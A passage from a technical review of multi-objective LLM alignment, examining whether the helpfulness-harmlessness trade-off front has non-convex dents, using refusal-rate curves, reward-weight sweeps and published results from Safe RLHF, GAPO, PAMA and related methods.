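where E_x is the average over prompts and E_y the average over the reference model's responses. The developer samples and scores responses from the reference model, finds the λ that minimises D, and then trains once with that λ held fixed.

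In the earlier three-response example, where the reference model usually gives a half-answer, setting β = 0.1 and a minimum harmlessness of 0.486 gives a lowest D of 0.360, at λ = 1. The objective there, H + S − 0.1·KL, is twice ½H + ½S − 0.05·KL, so the best policy is the equally weighted one at β = 0.05 in the earlier table. That policy's helpfulness minus the penalty is also 0.360, so there is no duality gap. The sweep at β = 0.05 still had a small dent in its unpenalised scores, so dents that come from the penalty don't show up as a duality gap.

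A developer could run this test on a real model. D(λ) is an upper bound on the best penalised helpfulness that any policy can achieve within the limit, and a trained model that meets the limit provides a lower bound. The difference between these bounds is at least as large as the gap. A small difference would therefore rule out a deep dent in the penalised front at that limit, but a large one might only mean that training did not reach the best policy. None of the experiments described here reports this difference.

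Huang and colleagues used the Alpaca model and the published reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and scored 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They set eight targets for the change in average safety relative to Alpaca, from −1.4 to 5.4 points on the reversed cost scale, and calculated a multiplier for each. They trained a model with each multiplier, using DPO on preferences simulated from the weighted scores. The models' measured safety was close to the predictions and nearly met the targets.

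Fixed weights therefore produced a series of intermediate levels of safety. If the front had a deep dent between its extremes, the models should have clustered at the dent's two ends and missed the targets in between, unless the KL penalty smoothed the jump. The result covers only safety, measured with the scores used in training, so it is good evidence that weights can control the balance but weaker evidence about the shape of the front.

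Huang and colleagues also used GPT-4-turbo to compare their models with others, including the first-round Safe RLHF model. They measured helpfulness on benign prompts and safety on the prompts from Dai and colleagues. Larger multipliers gave safer but less helpful models, and at any given level of helpfulness, the models with precalculated multipliers were the safest. A fixed weight therefore did better than a changing one on the same base model, the reverse of what Dai and colleagues found. The training algorithms also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the multiplier, but it does suggest that the seven earlier models didn't do worse because their weights were fixed.

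The estimated multiplier stabilized after about 600 prompts, but it tended to be too high with fewer than 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict limits.

### Training for one goal after the other

Wachi and colleagues split the same objective into two training runs. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by exp((h + λs)/β), which is the product of exp(h/β) and exp(λs/β). A developer can therefore train for helpfulness with a KL weight of β, then train the resulting model for harmlessness with a KL weight of β/λ, measuring the KL divergence from that helpful model.

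They also tested this on Alpaca-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. They measured helpfulness and safety separately, using 129 benign prompts for helpfulness and 83 hostile ones for safety. Most versions of the method beat Safe RLHF on both measures, and changing β/λ moved the models along a trade-off curve. Near a 50% win rate, the standard errors are about 4.4 percentage points for helpfulness and 5.5 for safety, so a shallow dent or bulge in the curve would be hard to see.

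In theory, the order of the two runs makes no difference, so comparing the two orders gives a rough check on how close training came to the optimum. Results were mostly similar in either order, but one model trained for safety first, with β/λ = 0.01, differed noticeably from its counterpart. Wachi and colleagues suspect optimisation error or the limits of the network. Replacing DPO in the safety run with KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad, had a larger effect and made the results much worse. Neither the order nor the algorithm changes the attainable set, so the shape of a measured curve can depend heavily on how the developer trains the models.

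Wachi and colleagues also averaged the parameters of the helpful model and the safer model trained from it. The averaged models did better than averages of two models trained separately, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Liu's dented curves came from averaging separately trained models, so the choice of models may explain some of the depth of the dents.

More recent work concentrates on guarantees. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) trains two models instead of the three that earlier methods needed, and bounds both the loss in performance and how far the result can break the limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses the oscillation between policy and multiplier, and guarantees convergence for the final model, not just for an average over training. Huang and colleagues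 note that the standard alternating method can fail to converge even on a convex problem, so a multiplier that keeps oscillating is not by itself evidence of a dent in the trade-off curve.

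## Curves drawn from refusal rates

The curves examined so far mostly plot reward-model scores, but many safety evaluations count refusals instead. A developer measures the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of benign requests it answers. The curve plots benign answers on the horizontal axis and harmful refusals on the vertical, and higher is better on both. Because each rate is an average over responses, flipping a coin to choose which of two models responds to each request gives expected rates on the straight line between the two models' points.

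### Refusal as classification

A model that either refuses or complies in full sorts requests into two classes. If it gives each request a suspicion score and refuses when the score exceeds a threshold, lowering the threshold makes it refuse more harmful requests and more benign ones. This traces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool from signal detection that is common in medical testing. An ROC chart usually plots the true positive rate (here, refusals of harmful requests) against the false positive rate (refusals of benign ones). The chart of refusal rates is its mirror image, so any dent in one curve also appears in the other.

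The slope of the curve determines whether it has a dent. When the threshold drops slightly, the model starts refusing the requests just below it. The ratio of harmful refusals gained to benign answers lost is

(density of harmful requests at that score) / (density of benign requests at that score)

If the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises, each further reduction in the threshold adds no more refusals of harmful requests per benign answer lost than the one before, and the curve has no dent. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) explains that statisticians call such models "proper".

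A policy that exactly maximises a weighted sum of the two rates satisfies this condition automatically. With weight w on benign answers and 1 − w on harmful refusals, refusing a request raises the sum when its likelihood ratio exceeds w/(1 − w). Changing w therefore moves a threshold on the likelihood ratio itself. A dent can appear only if the model's score puts requests in a different order, as in this example:

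| Suspicion score | Share of harmful requests | Share of benign requests | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 2% | 30 |
| Medium | 5% | 28% | 0.18 |
| Low | 35% | 70% | 0.5 |

The medium group consists mostly of benign requests with alarming words, such as how to shoot a portrait at night. The low group includes harmful requests in innocent wording. A model that refuses only the high group answers 98% of benign requests and refuses 60% of harmful ones. If it also refuses the medium group, it answers 70% of benign requests and refuses 65% of harmful ones. On a straight line from the first setting to refusing everything, a model that answers 70% of benign requests would refuse 71% of harmful ones, so the curve dips about 6 points below the line.

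Refusing the low group before the medium one would remove the dent. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (2020) proves that a threshold curve without dents is the best possible for its score, and shows how to build the best curve from a dented one. Training the model to recognise disguised requests would help more, because it would move the whole curve outward.

### A coin flip between two models

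Suppose model A answers 98% of benign requests and refuses 60% of harmful ones, while model B answers 70% and refuses 99%. A system that picks between them by coin flip for each request answers 84% and refuses 79.5% on average. A third model that answers 80% and refuses 78% does worse than this system on both rates, although neither A nor B alone beats it on both.

Scott, Niranjan and Prager (1998), in *Realisable Classifiers*, proved that choosing at random between two classifiers can reach any point on the line joining them. They tested this on a simple classifier whose threshold curve had dents because the two classes overlapped in several places. They drew the convex hull around the curve, then chose at random between the classifiers at its corners for 5,000 new cases. The results followed the hull closely.

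Provost and Fawcett (2001) showed in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that a classifier can have the lowest expected cost, for some combination of error costs and class frequencies, only if it lies on the hull. The third model lies inside the hull, so it is never the best choice. If one request in 100 is harmful, B is the best choice when answering a harmful request costs more than 71 times as much as refusing a benign one, and A is best below that ratio.

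A developer with a fixed limit on benign refusals may still want the coin flip. If the limit is 16% of benign requests, B exceeds it, but the coin flip stays within it and refuses 19.5 percentage points more harmful requests than A. Provost and Fawcett prove that under such a limit, some point on the hull does at least as well as any of the available classifiers.

### What retries do to the coin flip

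The coin flip refuses each harmful request with probability 79.5%, so it answers 20.5% of them on the first attempt, slightly fewer than the third model's 22%. But if a user sends the same request five times and each attempt is independent, the coin flip refuses all five with probability 0.795⁵, or 0.32, so the user gets an answer about 68% of the time. If the third model always treats the same request in the same way, it still answers only 22% after five attempts.

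The 68% figure is a worst case for that average refusal rate. Let q(x) be the probability that the system refuses request x. After n attempts, the share of harmful requests with at least one answer is

1 − average of q(x)ⁿ

For a given average of q, this share is largest when every request has the same q. Suppose instead that A and B each treat a request consistently, and that B refuses everything A refuses. Then both refuse 60% of harmful requests, both answer 1%, and the coin decides the other 39%. Five flips produce at least one answer for 97% of those, which brings the total share answered to 39%. Flipping the coin once per user, instead of once per attempt, would keep that total at 20.5% however often each user tried.

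A model's repeated responses to the same query are far from independent. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) sampled five responses to each of 1,379 queries. For 87% of the queries, the model either refused all five times or answered all five times. If every query had an independent 79.5% chance of refusal on each attempt, this would happen for only 32% of them. Most of the queries had nothing to do with safety, so the agreement on harmful requests could be higher or lower.

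### Varying a threshold within one model

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to begin every response with one of two special tokens, one for refusals and one for answers. The model refuses when the probability of the refusal token exceeds a threshold, which a developer can change without retraining. Their main test set, CoCoNot, has 1,000 queries that the model should refuse and 379 similar ones that it should answer. Safety is one of five categories of queries to refuse. The others include questions with missing information and requests for personal opinions.

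With ordinary sampling, the model answered 86.7% of the queries it should answer and refused 90.8% of the others, counting the five categories equally. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 changed these rates to 77.2% and 94.4%. Randomly switching between the ordinary model and one that refuses everything would give a refusal rate of 91.8% at the same answer rate. The lower threshold is therefore 2.6 points above the chord joining those two models, a little more than twice the standard error of that difference.

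Jain and colleagues also tested models trained on CoCoNot with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The safe prompts contain words that can trigger needless refusals, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" Besides the model with a single refusal token, they trained one with a separate token for each category. Turning the tokens off forces the model to begin with the answer token. The table counts partial refusals as answers:

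| Model | Refusal tokens | Safe prompts answered | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special tokens | – | 82.8% | 89.0% |
| One refusal token | On | 83.6% | 90.5% |
| One refusal token | Off | 94.4% | 63.5% |
| One token per category | On | 88.0% | 88.5% |
| One token per category | Off | 93.2% | 72.5% |

A straight line connects the results for the single-token model's two settings. The category model lies 9 points above this line with its tokens on and 6 points above it with them off, so the four results together bulge outward. This is weak evidence of the curve's shape because the 9-point distance has a standard error of about 7 points and the results come from two separately trained models. GPT-4, which judged the responses, also counted some of the category model's refusals as answers because they gave a reason other than safety.

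The tokens only partly controlled refusals. The single-token model still refused 63.5% of unsafe prompts with its refusal token off, because it could begin with the answer token and then decline in words. Varying the threshold therefore traces only part of the model's possible curve.

The token's probabilities were also poorly calibrated, meaning the predicted refusal rates didn't match the actual ones. A standard rescaling of the probabilities reduced the average error from 0.27 to 0.23. With one refusal token and one answer token, this kind of rescaling doesn't change which requests score higher, so it leaves the ROC curve unchanged, and poor calibration alone doesn't indicate a dent.

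### Varying the weight on safety rules

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe an experiment at OpenAI that comes closer to a sweep over reward weights. A language model grades each response on simple statements, such as whether it contains an apology or disallowed content. The training reward is

helpfulness reward + Σ wᵢ·φᵢ

where φᵢ is the grader's probability that statement i, or a combination of such statements, is true, and wᵢ is its weight. In one test, the researchers set the weights by hand and then multiplied them all by ten. A third model had the same kind of supervised training but no rule-based reward, so it serves as the zero-weight end of the sweep.

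| Multiplier on the rules | Benign requests answered | Responses without disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.6% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 96.2% |
| 10 | 87.7% | 98.6% |

The published table appears to have the headings of these two columns swapped, since it otherwise contradicts the paper's text. Correcting this doesn't affect the chord test, because a point stays on the same side of the chord when the axes are swapped. The middle model is 0.7 points above the chord, with a standard error of about 2.4, so the curve can't be distinguished from a straight line. The weighted sum also produced a model between the extremes. A model whose weights the researchers fitted to ranked examples scored 93.7% and 94.5%, which is about 3 points above the same chord but also within the likely error.

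Mu and colleagues also compared three larger models. They trained the first only on helpfulness data, the second on human safety data as well, and the third with the helpfulness reward combined with the rules. These setups differ in more than one weight, but they show how strongly a chord test depends on the choice of prompts and grader. Each pair in the table gives the share of benign requests answered and the share of responses without disallowed content. The WildChat prompts are 790 unsafe prompts that the researchers selected from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

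| Prompts and grader | Helpfulness only | Human safety data | Rules | Rules model above the chord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat and XSTest, human raters | (98.1, 93.6) | (84.7, 100.0) | (97.0, 97.3) | 3.1 |
| OpenAI's own prompts, rule grader | (97.8, 87.0) | (84.4, 99.0) | (95.0, 94.0) | 4.4 |
| XSTest and WildChat, rule grader | (99.5, 69.3) | (95.5, 99.8) | (99.5, 96.0) | 26.7 |
| XSTest and WildChat, Llama Guard for safety | (99.5, 85.7) | (95.5, 98.8) | (99.5, 95.2) | 9.5 |

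The rules model is above the chord in every row. In the first two rows, its distance from the chord is about twice the standard error. The last two rows use the same responses, but the distance is 26.7 points with the rule grader and 9.5 points with Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, because Llama Guard marked far more of the helpfulness-only model's responses as safe than the rule grader did. The rule grader also resembles the reward used in training, so its scores could favour the rules model.

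### Varying the proportion of safety data

Developers can also move a model along the curve by changing its training data. Mu and colleagues varied the ratio of prompts the model should refuse to prompts it should answer, and found a clear trade-off between safety and needless refusals. They plot the results but don't give the numerical rates, so a chord test isn't possible.

An earlier mistake in the same project shows how abruptly training data can change a model's refusal rate. The first version trained on human safety data refused every benign prompt in the evaluation. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's data, but they contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, so the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. After the researchers added a bad refusal to the comparisons for every benign safety prompt and retrained, the larger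 model answered about 84% of the benign prompts. A sweep that included only the first version and a helpfulness-only model would have shown a gap between two extremes that was caused by a faulty reward model.

Mixing two datasets doesn't necessarily produce a model between those trained on each one. Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, trained a Mistral model with DPO on helpfulness data, on safety data and on both. They report scores instead of refusal rates:

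| Training | Helpfulness | Safety of generated responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness data | 10.99 | 62.94 |
| DPO, safety data | 4.34 | 96.91 |
| DPO, both | 14.71 | 39.71 |
| Their method, both | 13.33 | 95.24 |

The DPO model trained on both datasets was the most helpful of the four but much less safe than either single-dataset model. Zhang and colleagues' method labels each pair of responses according to both goals, so a more helpful response isn't preferred if it is unsafe and the alternative is safe. The model trained this way does better than picking between the two single-dataset models at random with equal probability, which would score 7.67 and 79.9. A curve drawn by varying the proportion of safety data can therefore depend as much on the training loss as on the proportions.

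### Why a chart of different companies' models isn't a front

Benchmarks of needless refusals make it easy to plot many models together. OR-Bench (2024), like XSTest, measures these refusals across a range of language models. A benchmark's refusal rates depend on its prompts. Mu and colleagues' model trained on human safety data answered 95.5% of XSTest's benign prompts but only 84.4% of OpenAI's own benign prompts, which include more borderline cases.

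A scatter plot of different companies' models doesn't show the front for any of them, even when all the models are tested on identical prompts. Each model is one point on its own curve, and some models distinguish harmful requests from benign ones better than others. Suppose A, B and the third model in the coin-flip example came from three companies. The third would appear to lie in a dent, but that might only be because it classifies requests less accurately. Its developer's possible settings could still form a convex curve that lies inside the other companies' curves.

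The opposite error is also possible, because several models with dented curves could form an outward-bending scatter if each company chose a good setting. The hull of the scatter is useful to a customer who can send requests to any of the models. But a developer who wants to know whether a weighted sum misses compromises needs several models from one training setup that differ only in the sum's weights.

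### Partial answers as a third action

All the refusal curves above come from sorting responses into refusals and full answers. Some responses are partial answers, and the graders had to put many of these into one of the two groups. Jain and colleagues told their CoCoNot grader to count a disclaimer followed by an answer as an answer. When they checked 150 labels by hand, they found 13 errors, and 12 of them were qualified answers that should have counted as refusals.

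Two rates can also hide an improvement. Suppose honest and malicious users send the same question, so no classifier can tell them apart. Refusing at random can then reach only points on the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Suppose also that a partial answer gives honest users 70% of the benefit and malicious users 20% of the harmful help. On graded scores, always giving this answer scores (0.7, 0.8), far above the line. A binary grader would place it at (1, 0) or (0, 1), depending on how it labelled the response.

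On the graded scores, this partial answer has the highest weighted sum for any weight on helpfulness between 0.22 and 0.73. If it scored only (0.4, 0.4), it would not have the highest sum at any weight. A third action can therefore push the front outward or lie inside it, and refusal rates don't show which.

Training can also discourage partial answers. When Mu and colleagues' policy calls for a firm refusal, the ideal response contains only a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Their policy allows more supportive responses to people at risk of self-harm. A sweep of models trained under such rules can only show trade-offs among the responses the rules permit.

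OpenAI changed this approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that judges the safety of the response instead of the apparent intent of the request. The reward penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and credits both direct answers and indirect help, such as a safe alternative. GPT-5 was safer than OpenAI's earlier model o3 on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. Its mistakes were less severe, and it was substantially more helpful. The paper attributes the gain in helpfulness to replacing flat refusals with safe redirections and with partial answers that a user can't use to cause harm. The two models differ in more than their safety training, but the paper reports the same pattern in controlled experiments.

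These results show that partial answers can improve both helpfulness and harmlessness. They don't show whether the old curve had a dent, because the new training changed the reward and made different responses more common. A test for dents would need several models trained this way with different penalties for unsafe content, with their responses scored for severity and usefulness.

Some later work keeps refusals but makes them more useful. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests it refuses. If the method works as intended, both refusal rates stay the same, so the model stays at the same point on the chart even though its refusals become more helpful.

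## What methods built for non-convex fronts have gained

Several recent training methods for language models start from the claim that weighted sums fail because the trade-off front is non-convex. If that were the reason, methods that can reach the non-convex parts of the front should find compromises that no weighted sum reaches. In most of the published gains, however, the new models beat the weighted-sum models on several scores at once, which usually points to a problem with how the weighted-sum models were trained.

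### What the papers prove and what they cite

Lu and colleagues, who change the reward weights during training, cite the Roijers and Hayes surveys for the claim that fixed weights miss part of the front. For the same claim, *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a textbook on convex optimisation, and *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof about multi-task learning. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) argues more generally that fixed weights neglect conflicts between rewards.

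The cited works show that weighted sums can miss compromises on some fronts, but not that a language model has such a front. None of the four papers measures a non-convex region in a language model's front, and their own theorems are about optimisation. For example, Li and colleagues prove that their update improves every score whenever a small change can do so, and He and Maghsudi prove that their algorithm converges to a point where no small change improves every score.

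*Barriers to Pareto Steerability in Preference-Conditioned LLM Alignment*, a paper on the ICLR 2026 website, makes the most direct claim about helpfulness and harmlessness. It studies single models that take the desired balance as an input, and describes two recurring failures. In the "Optimization Gap", conflicting gradients fragment the model's behaviour across preferences. In the "Geometric Gap", a weighted sum can't recover non-convex regions of the trade-off. According to the abstract, fixing only one gap was not enough in the setting studied, and the paper evaluates a framework meant to fix both.

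This claim deserves more weight than a citation because it comes from experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness themselves. A real dent in the front is possible, since a single network that has to serve every balance of goals may be unable to represent some mixtures. But the abstract gives no scores, KL divergences or error estimates. Evidence for a dent would also have to rule out two other reasons a non-linear rule can improve coverage: the front may be straight, so that all the compromises tie at one weight, or a small β may squeeze them into a narrow band of weights.

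### Why a non-linear network needn't have a dented front

Lu and colleagues also argue that because a parameterised policy's responses are random, the mapping from its parameters to scores is highly non-linear and non-convex, so no fixed weighting can find the best trade-offs.

A non-linear mapping from a network's parameters to its behavior doesn't by itself determine the shape of the front. Suppose a network has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. It complies with probability θ², refuses with probability (1 − θ)² and otherwise gives a partial answer. With scores written as (helpfulness, harmlessness), complying scores (1, 0) and refusing scores (0, 1). If a partial answer scores (0.7, 0.7), the model at θ = 0.5 averages (0.6, 0.6) and the curve bends outward. If a partial answer scores (0.3, 0.3) instead, the mapping from θ to the probabilities is unchanged, but the model averages (0.4, 0.4)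 and the curve has a dent.

The dent in the second case also depends on a restriction that keeps the network from complying and refusing equally often without giving partial answers half the time. A second parameter that controlled partial answers separately would let it reach (0.5, 0.5), and the dent would disappear. Non-linearity therefore implies a dent only if there is some mixture of the network's own models that it can't match, and no other model it can produce is at least as good as that mixture. Randomness doesn't support the inference either, since unrestricted random policies have a convex attainable set.

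*SURF* makes the same point about training with a KL penalty. Although the problem is generally non-convex in the policy, every point on the front maximises some weighted sum under the paper's assumptions.

### What a dent would look like in the results

If a dent in the front were the only problem, the weighted-sum models would still be good, but they would cluster at the dent's edges. A method that could reach the dent would add models between them without dominating any of the existing ones.

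When a new method beats a weighted-sum model on both scores, as in the Safe RLHF comparison, either the weighted-sum run failed to maximize its own objective, or the new model has moved further from the reference model and would incur a larger KL penalty. Errors in the scores can also produce this pattern, but non-convexity in the front can't.

### Tchebycheff training

Weighted Tchebycheff training can hold a model inside a dent. It minimises

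max{ w·(z_h − H(θ)), (1 − w)·(z_s − S(θ)) }

where z_h and z_s are the ideal helpfulness and harmlessness scores. In the simplest version, the algorithm estimates both averages from a batch of responses, finds the larger weighted shortfall, and trains on that reward alone for one step. If this raises harmlessness so far that helpfulness has the larger shortfall, the next step trains on helpfulness. A smoother version replaces the maximum M of the two shortfalls d₁ and d₂ with

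μ·log( exp(d₁/μ) + exp(d₂/μ) )

Training then uses both rewards at every step and favours the one that is further behind. As μ shrinks, the formula approaches the maximum.

The table shows how this differs from other rules on the one-parameter network. Each rule starts at θ = 0.6 with equal weights, and the Tchebycheff rule uses (1, 1) as its ideal point. "Combined gradients" means the multiple-gradient descent algorithm described below.

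| | Partial answer scores (0.7, 0.7) | Partial answer scores (0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | (0.70, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.30) |
| Weighted sum | moves to (0.60, 0.60) | moves to (1, 0) |
| Tchebycheff | moves to (0.60, 0.60) | moves to (0.40, 0.40) |
| Combined gradients | stays at (0.70, 0.50) | stays at (0.50, 0.30) |

In the dented case, the gradient of the equally weighted sum is zero at θ = 0.5, but the sum rises in both directions from there, so any small disturbance sends the model to one end. The Tchebycheff rule pushes the model back to the middle, because moving either way increases one of the shortfalls.

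The measured gains don't match this theoretical advantage. In the Panacea experiments, the weighted sum gave slightly better and more even curves than the Tchebycheff rule on both Llama models. *Barriers to Pareto Steerability* combines a geometry-aware rule with meta-learning, so measuring the rule's own contribution would require results for each part alone and for both together.

### Methods that combine gradients

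Li and colleagues and He and Maghsudi both build on the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA). It calculates a gradient for each score, g_h and g_s, and chooses the α between 0 and 1 that minimises

‖α·g_h + (1 − α)·g_s‖²

The model's parameters then move in the direction of this combination. A small enough step raises both scores unless the combination is zero. In that case, the model is at a Pareto-stationary point, where no small change to the parameters raises both.

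Every interior point of a smooth front, including any in a dent, is Pareto-stationary, but so are many points off the front. In the one-parameter network, raising θ always raises helpfulness and lowers harmlessness, so every value of θ is Pareto-stationary and MGDA never moves. MGDA can stop in a dent if it starts there, but it can't be set to target a particular compromise, and the model it stops at may be worse than another on both scores.

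MGDA also favours the score with the smaller gradient. If the gradients are perpendicular, with length 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, α is 0.1 and both scores rise at the same rate. Li and colleagues object that this slows a score that still has much room to improve. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p. With p = 1 and two scores, the best α is always one half. In the example, helpfulness then rises three times as fast as harmlessness.

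A second version, P-GAPO, lets the user set a weight λ on helpfulness:

θ_new = θ + η·[ λ·g_h/‖g_h‖ + (1 − λ)·g_s/‖g_s‖ ]

where η is the step size. At each step, this is a weighted sum whose weights are in the ratio λ/‖g_h‖ to (1 − λ)/‖g_s‖. With lengths of 3 and 1 and λ = 0.5, the effective weight on helpfulness is 0.25. P-GAPO and an ordinary weighted sum at the same nominal weight therefore train for different balances, and comparing them point by point can be misleading.

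At an interior point of a smooth front, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so after the rule scales them to length 1, they cancel only if λ is 0.5. With exact gradients and any other λ, the model would keep moving towards one end of the front. Noisy gradients and a limited training run can stop it earlier, so P-GAPO's middle models may depend on when training ends.

### GAPO's results on helpfulness and harmlessness

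Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They published scores for two models each trained on a single goal and several trained on both, so the models trained on both can be compared with the chord, the straight line between the two single-goal models. The table gives average scores on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set and distances from that chord.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Height above the chord |
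|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | – |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | – |
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.9 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 6.9 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 14.5 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | 7.48 | 7.92 | 16.7 |

Every model between the ends is above the chord. GAPO's is 16.7 points above it, too far to be explained by sampling error on a test set of about 8,200 prompts. The GAPO model also has a higher equally weighted sum than either end, at 15.4 against −2.3 and 5.8. These models come from different algorithms and don't form a sweep, but they show no sign of a dent in the front between the two ends.

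Li and colleagues compared P-GAPO directly with weighted sums at weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. P-GAPO mostly did better at 0.4 and 0.6, while the weighted sum did slightly better at 0.2 and 0.8. They explain the latter result by noting that a weighted sum can pursue the main goal directly when the user strongly favours one. P-GAPO's advantage at the middle weights is consistent with easier optimisation when gradients conflict, though the different effective weights could also contribute.

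These scores came from the reward models used in training. Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to compare responses, using 129 benign prompts for helpfulness and 83 hostile prompts for harmlessness. GAPO with p = 1 did well on both, but that comparison didn't include the weighted-sum sweep.

### PAMA's shortcut

Calculating and combining full gradients is expensive for a model with billions of parameters. He and Maghsudi's algorithm, PAMA, replaces them with advantages. An advantage measures how much better a response, or a token in it, did on a score than the model expected. PAMA sets negative advantages to zero and chooses non-negative weights c_i, adding up to 1, that minimise

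(c₁A₁ + c₂A₂)²

The smallest possible combined advantage is the smaller of A₁ and A₂. If the algorithm finds this minimum separately for each sample, it reinforces only text that scored better than expected on both measures, which resembles training on the smaller of the two rewards.

This could keep a model from reaching good compromises. In the earlier three-response example, the reference model mostly gives half-answers, which score (0.3, 0.3), and it averages 0.34 on each score. Complying is below average on harmlessness, refusing is below average on helpfulness, and a half-answer is slightly below average on both. All three therefore have a combined advantage of zero, and the model stays at (0.34, 0.34), even though an even mixture of complying and refusing would score (0.5, 0.5).

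He and Maghsudi tested PAMA by pairing a reward for response length with one for positive sentiment in GPT-2's film reviews, humour in GPT-2 XL's responses, and harmlessness in LLaMA-2 7B's. On film reviews, PAMA beat a fixed weighted sum on both rewards, which a non-convex front can't explain. In the humour test, the weighted sum raised length but hardly improved humour. An unsuitable weight can cause this when one reward has a larger range or is easier to raise, so the test needed several weights.

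PAMA's code was not public, so Lu and colleagues later reimplemented it for mathematical problems. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, their version averaged 36% accuracy with responses of about 1,940 tokens. Fixed weights gave about 83% accuracy with 650 to 701 tokens. The reimplementation may not match the original, but the result shows that a guarantee of Pareto stationarity is little indication of performance.

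### Dynamic reward weighting

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the Math500 problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They calculated each reward with simple rules, such as checking for explicit steps marked by words like "first" and "second" to score clarity. Another experiment used SafeSQL, where code must return the right data and resist injection attacks. None of the experiments examined the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

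Their first method keeps the user's weights and multiplies the whole weighted reward by

0.5 + 1.5·tanh(ΔHV)

where ΔHV is the hypervolume that the latest checkpoint adds to the front found so far. The multiplier is the same for every reward, so it strengthens or weakens an update without changing the balance between goals. It therefore can't steer training into a dent. With standard GRPO, it should have almost no effect, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group of answers and the multiplier cancels. The method beat fixed weights on all three measures in four of nine comparisons, one of them with GRPO. Unless the implementation omitted that division, the GRPO gain probably came from variation between runs.

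The second method does change the balance. It updates each weight by

w_i ← w_i·exp(η·I_i/μ), with I_i = g_i·(g₁ + … + g_K)

where η is a learning rate and μ controls how fast the weights change. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A reward gains weight when its gradient is large and points in the same direction as the others. With only two rewards, the product g₁·g₂ appears in both I₁ and I₂ and cancels from the ratio of the weights. The rule then shifts weight to the reward with the longer gradient, whatever the shape of the front.

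In the mathematics experiment, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. Lu and colleagues explain that conciseness is easy to learn while accuracy keeps improving. When they trained for one reward at a time, conciseness reached its best level at about step 165 and clarity after step 240. These different learning speeds are a good reason to change weights during training, whether or not the front is convex.

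The second method beat three fixed weightings in its own experiment, but those baselines were much weaker than the fixed-weight models in the first experiment. The table shows results for the weighting that emphasised conciseness and clarity. Each entry gives accuracy, response length in tokens and clarity, averaged over the checkpoints on a run's front.

| Algorithm | Fixed weights, first experiment | Fixed weights, second experiment | Gradient-based weights |
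|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.837 / 650 / 0.970 | 0.835 / 842 / 0.950 | 0.836 / 650 / 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | 0.778 / 676 / 0.985 | 0.755 / 1,361 / 0.825 | 0.802 / 1,202 / 0.868 |
| RLOO | 0.830 / 565 / 0.967 | 0.830 / 824 / 0.940 | 0.820 / 701 / 0.980 |

With GRPO, fixed weights in the first experiment did about as well as changing weights in the second. With REINFORCE, they gave much shorter and clearer answers at slightly lower accuracy. The second experiment used a declining learning rate and practically disabled clipping (a limit on the size of each update) to suit the new method. These settings affected the results at least as much as the choice between fixed and changing weights.

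Lu and colleagues also describe a case closer to the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. With Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, shorter responses were consistently less accurate, and the new methods gained little. They suggest that the models had too little capacity or that earlier training had already made the easy improvements.

### One model with a target for each score

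He and colleagues trained a single Llama-2 model to follow a preference vector p = (p₁, p₂) in its prompt. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), maximises

c₁·(p₁J₁ + p₂J₂) − c₂·max{0, MSE(R, p) − φ}

where J₁ and J₂ are the usual training objectives, R contains the average normalised rewards, MSE is the mean squared error and φ is a tolerance. An approximation to MGDA sets c₁ and c₂ at each step. The first term is a weighted sum, and the second pulls the rewards towards a target.

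Setting a target for each reward can keep a model at a compromise that a weighted sum would move it away from, including one in a non-convex part of the front. But the penalty applies both above and below the target, so it can lower a reward that exceeds its target. Under the normalisation that He and colleagues use, a target of 0.5 is one standard deviation below the running average reward. Following the user's preference can therefore conflict with raising the rewards.

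In the illustrative task, a fisherman divides his time between catching fish and gathering wood. MOC's solutions follow the requested proportions, while the weighted sum's solutions mostly produce one good and neglect the other. The front is the straight line fish + wood = 100, so the weighted sum is correctly maximized at one end whenever its weights are unequal. The example shows the problem of ties on a straight front, which has no dent.

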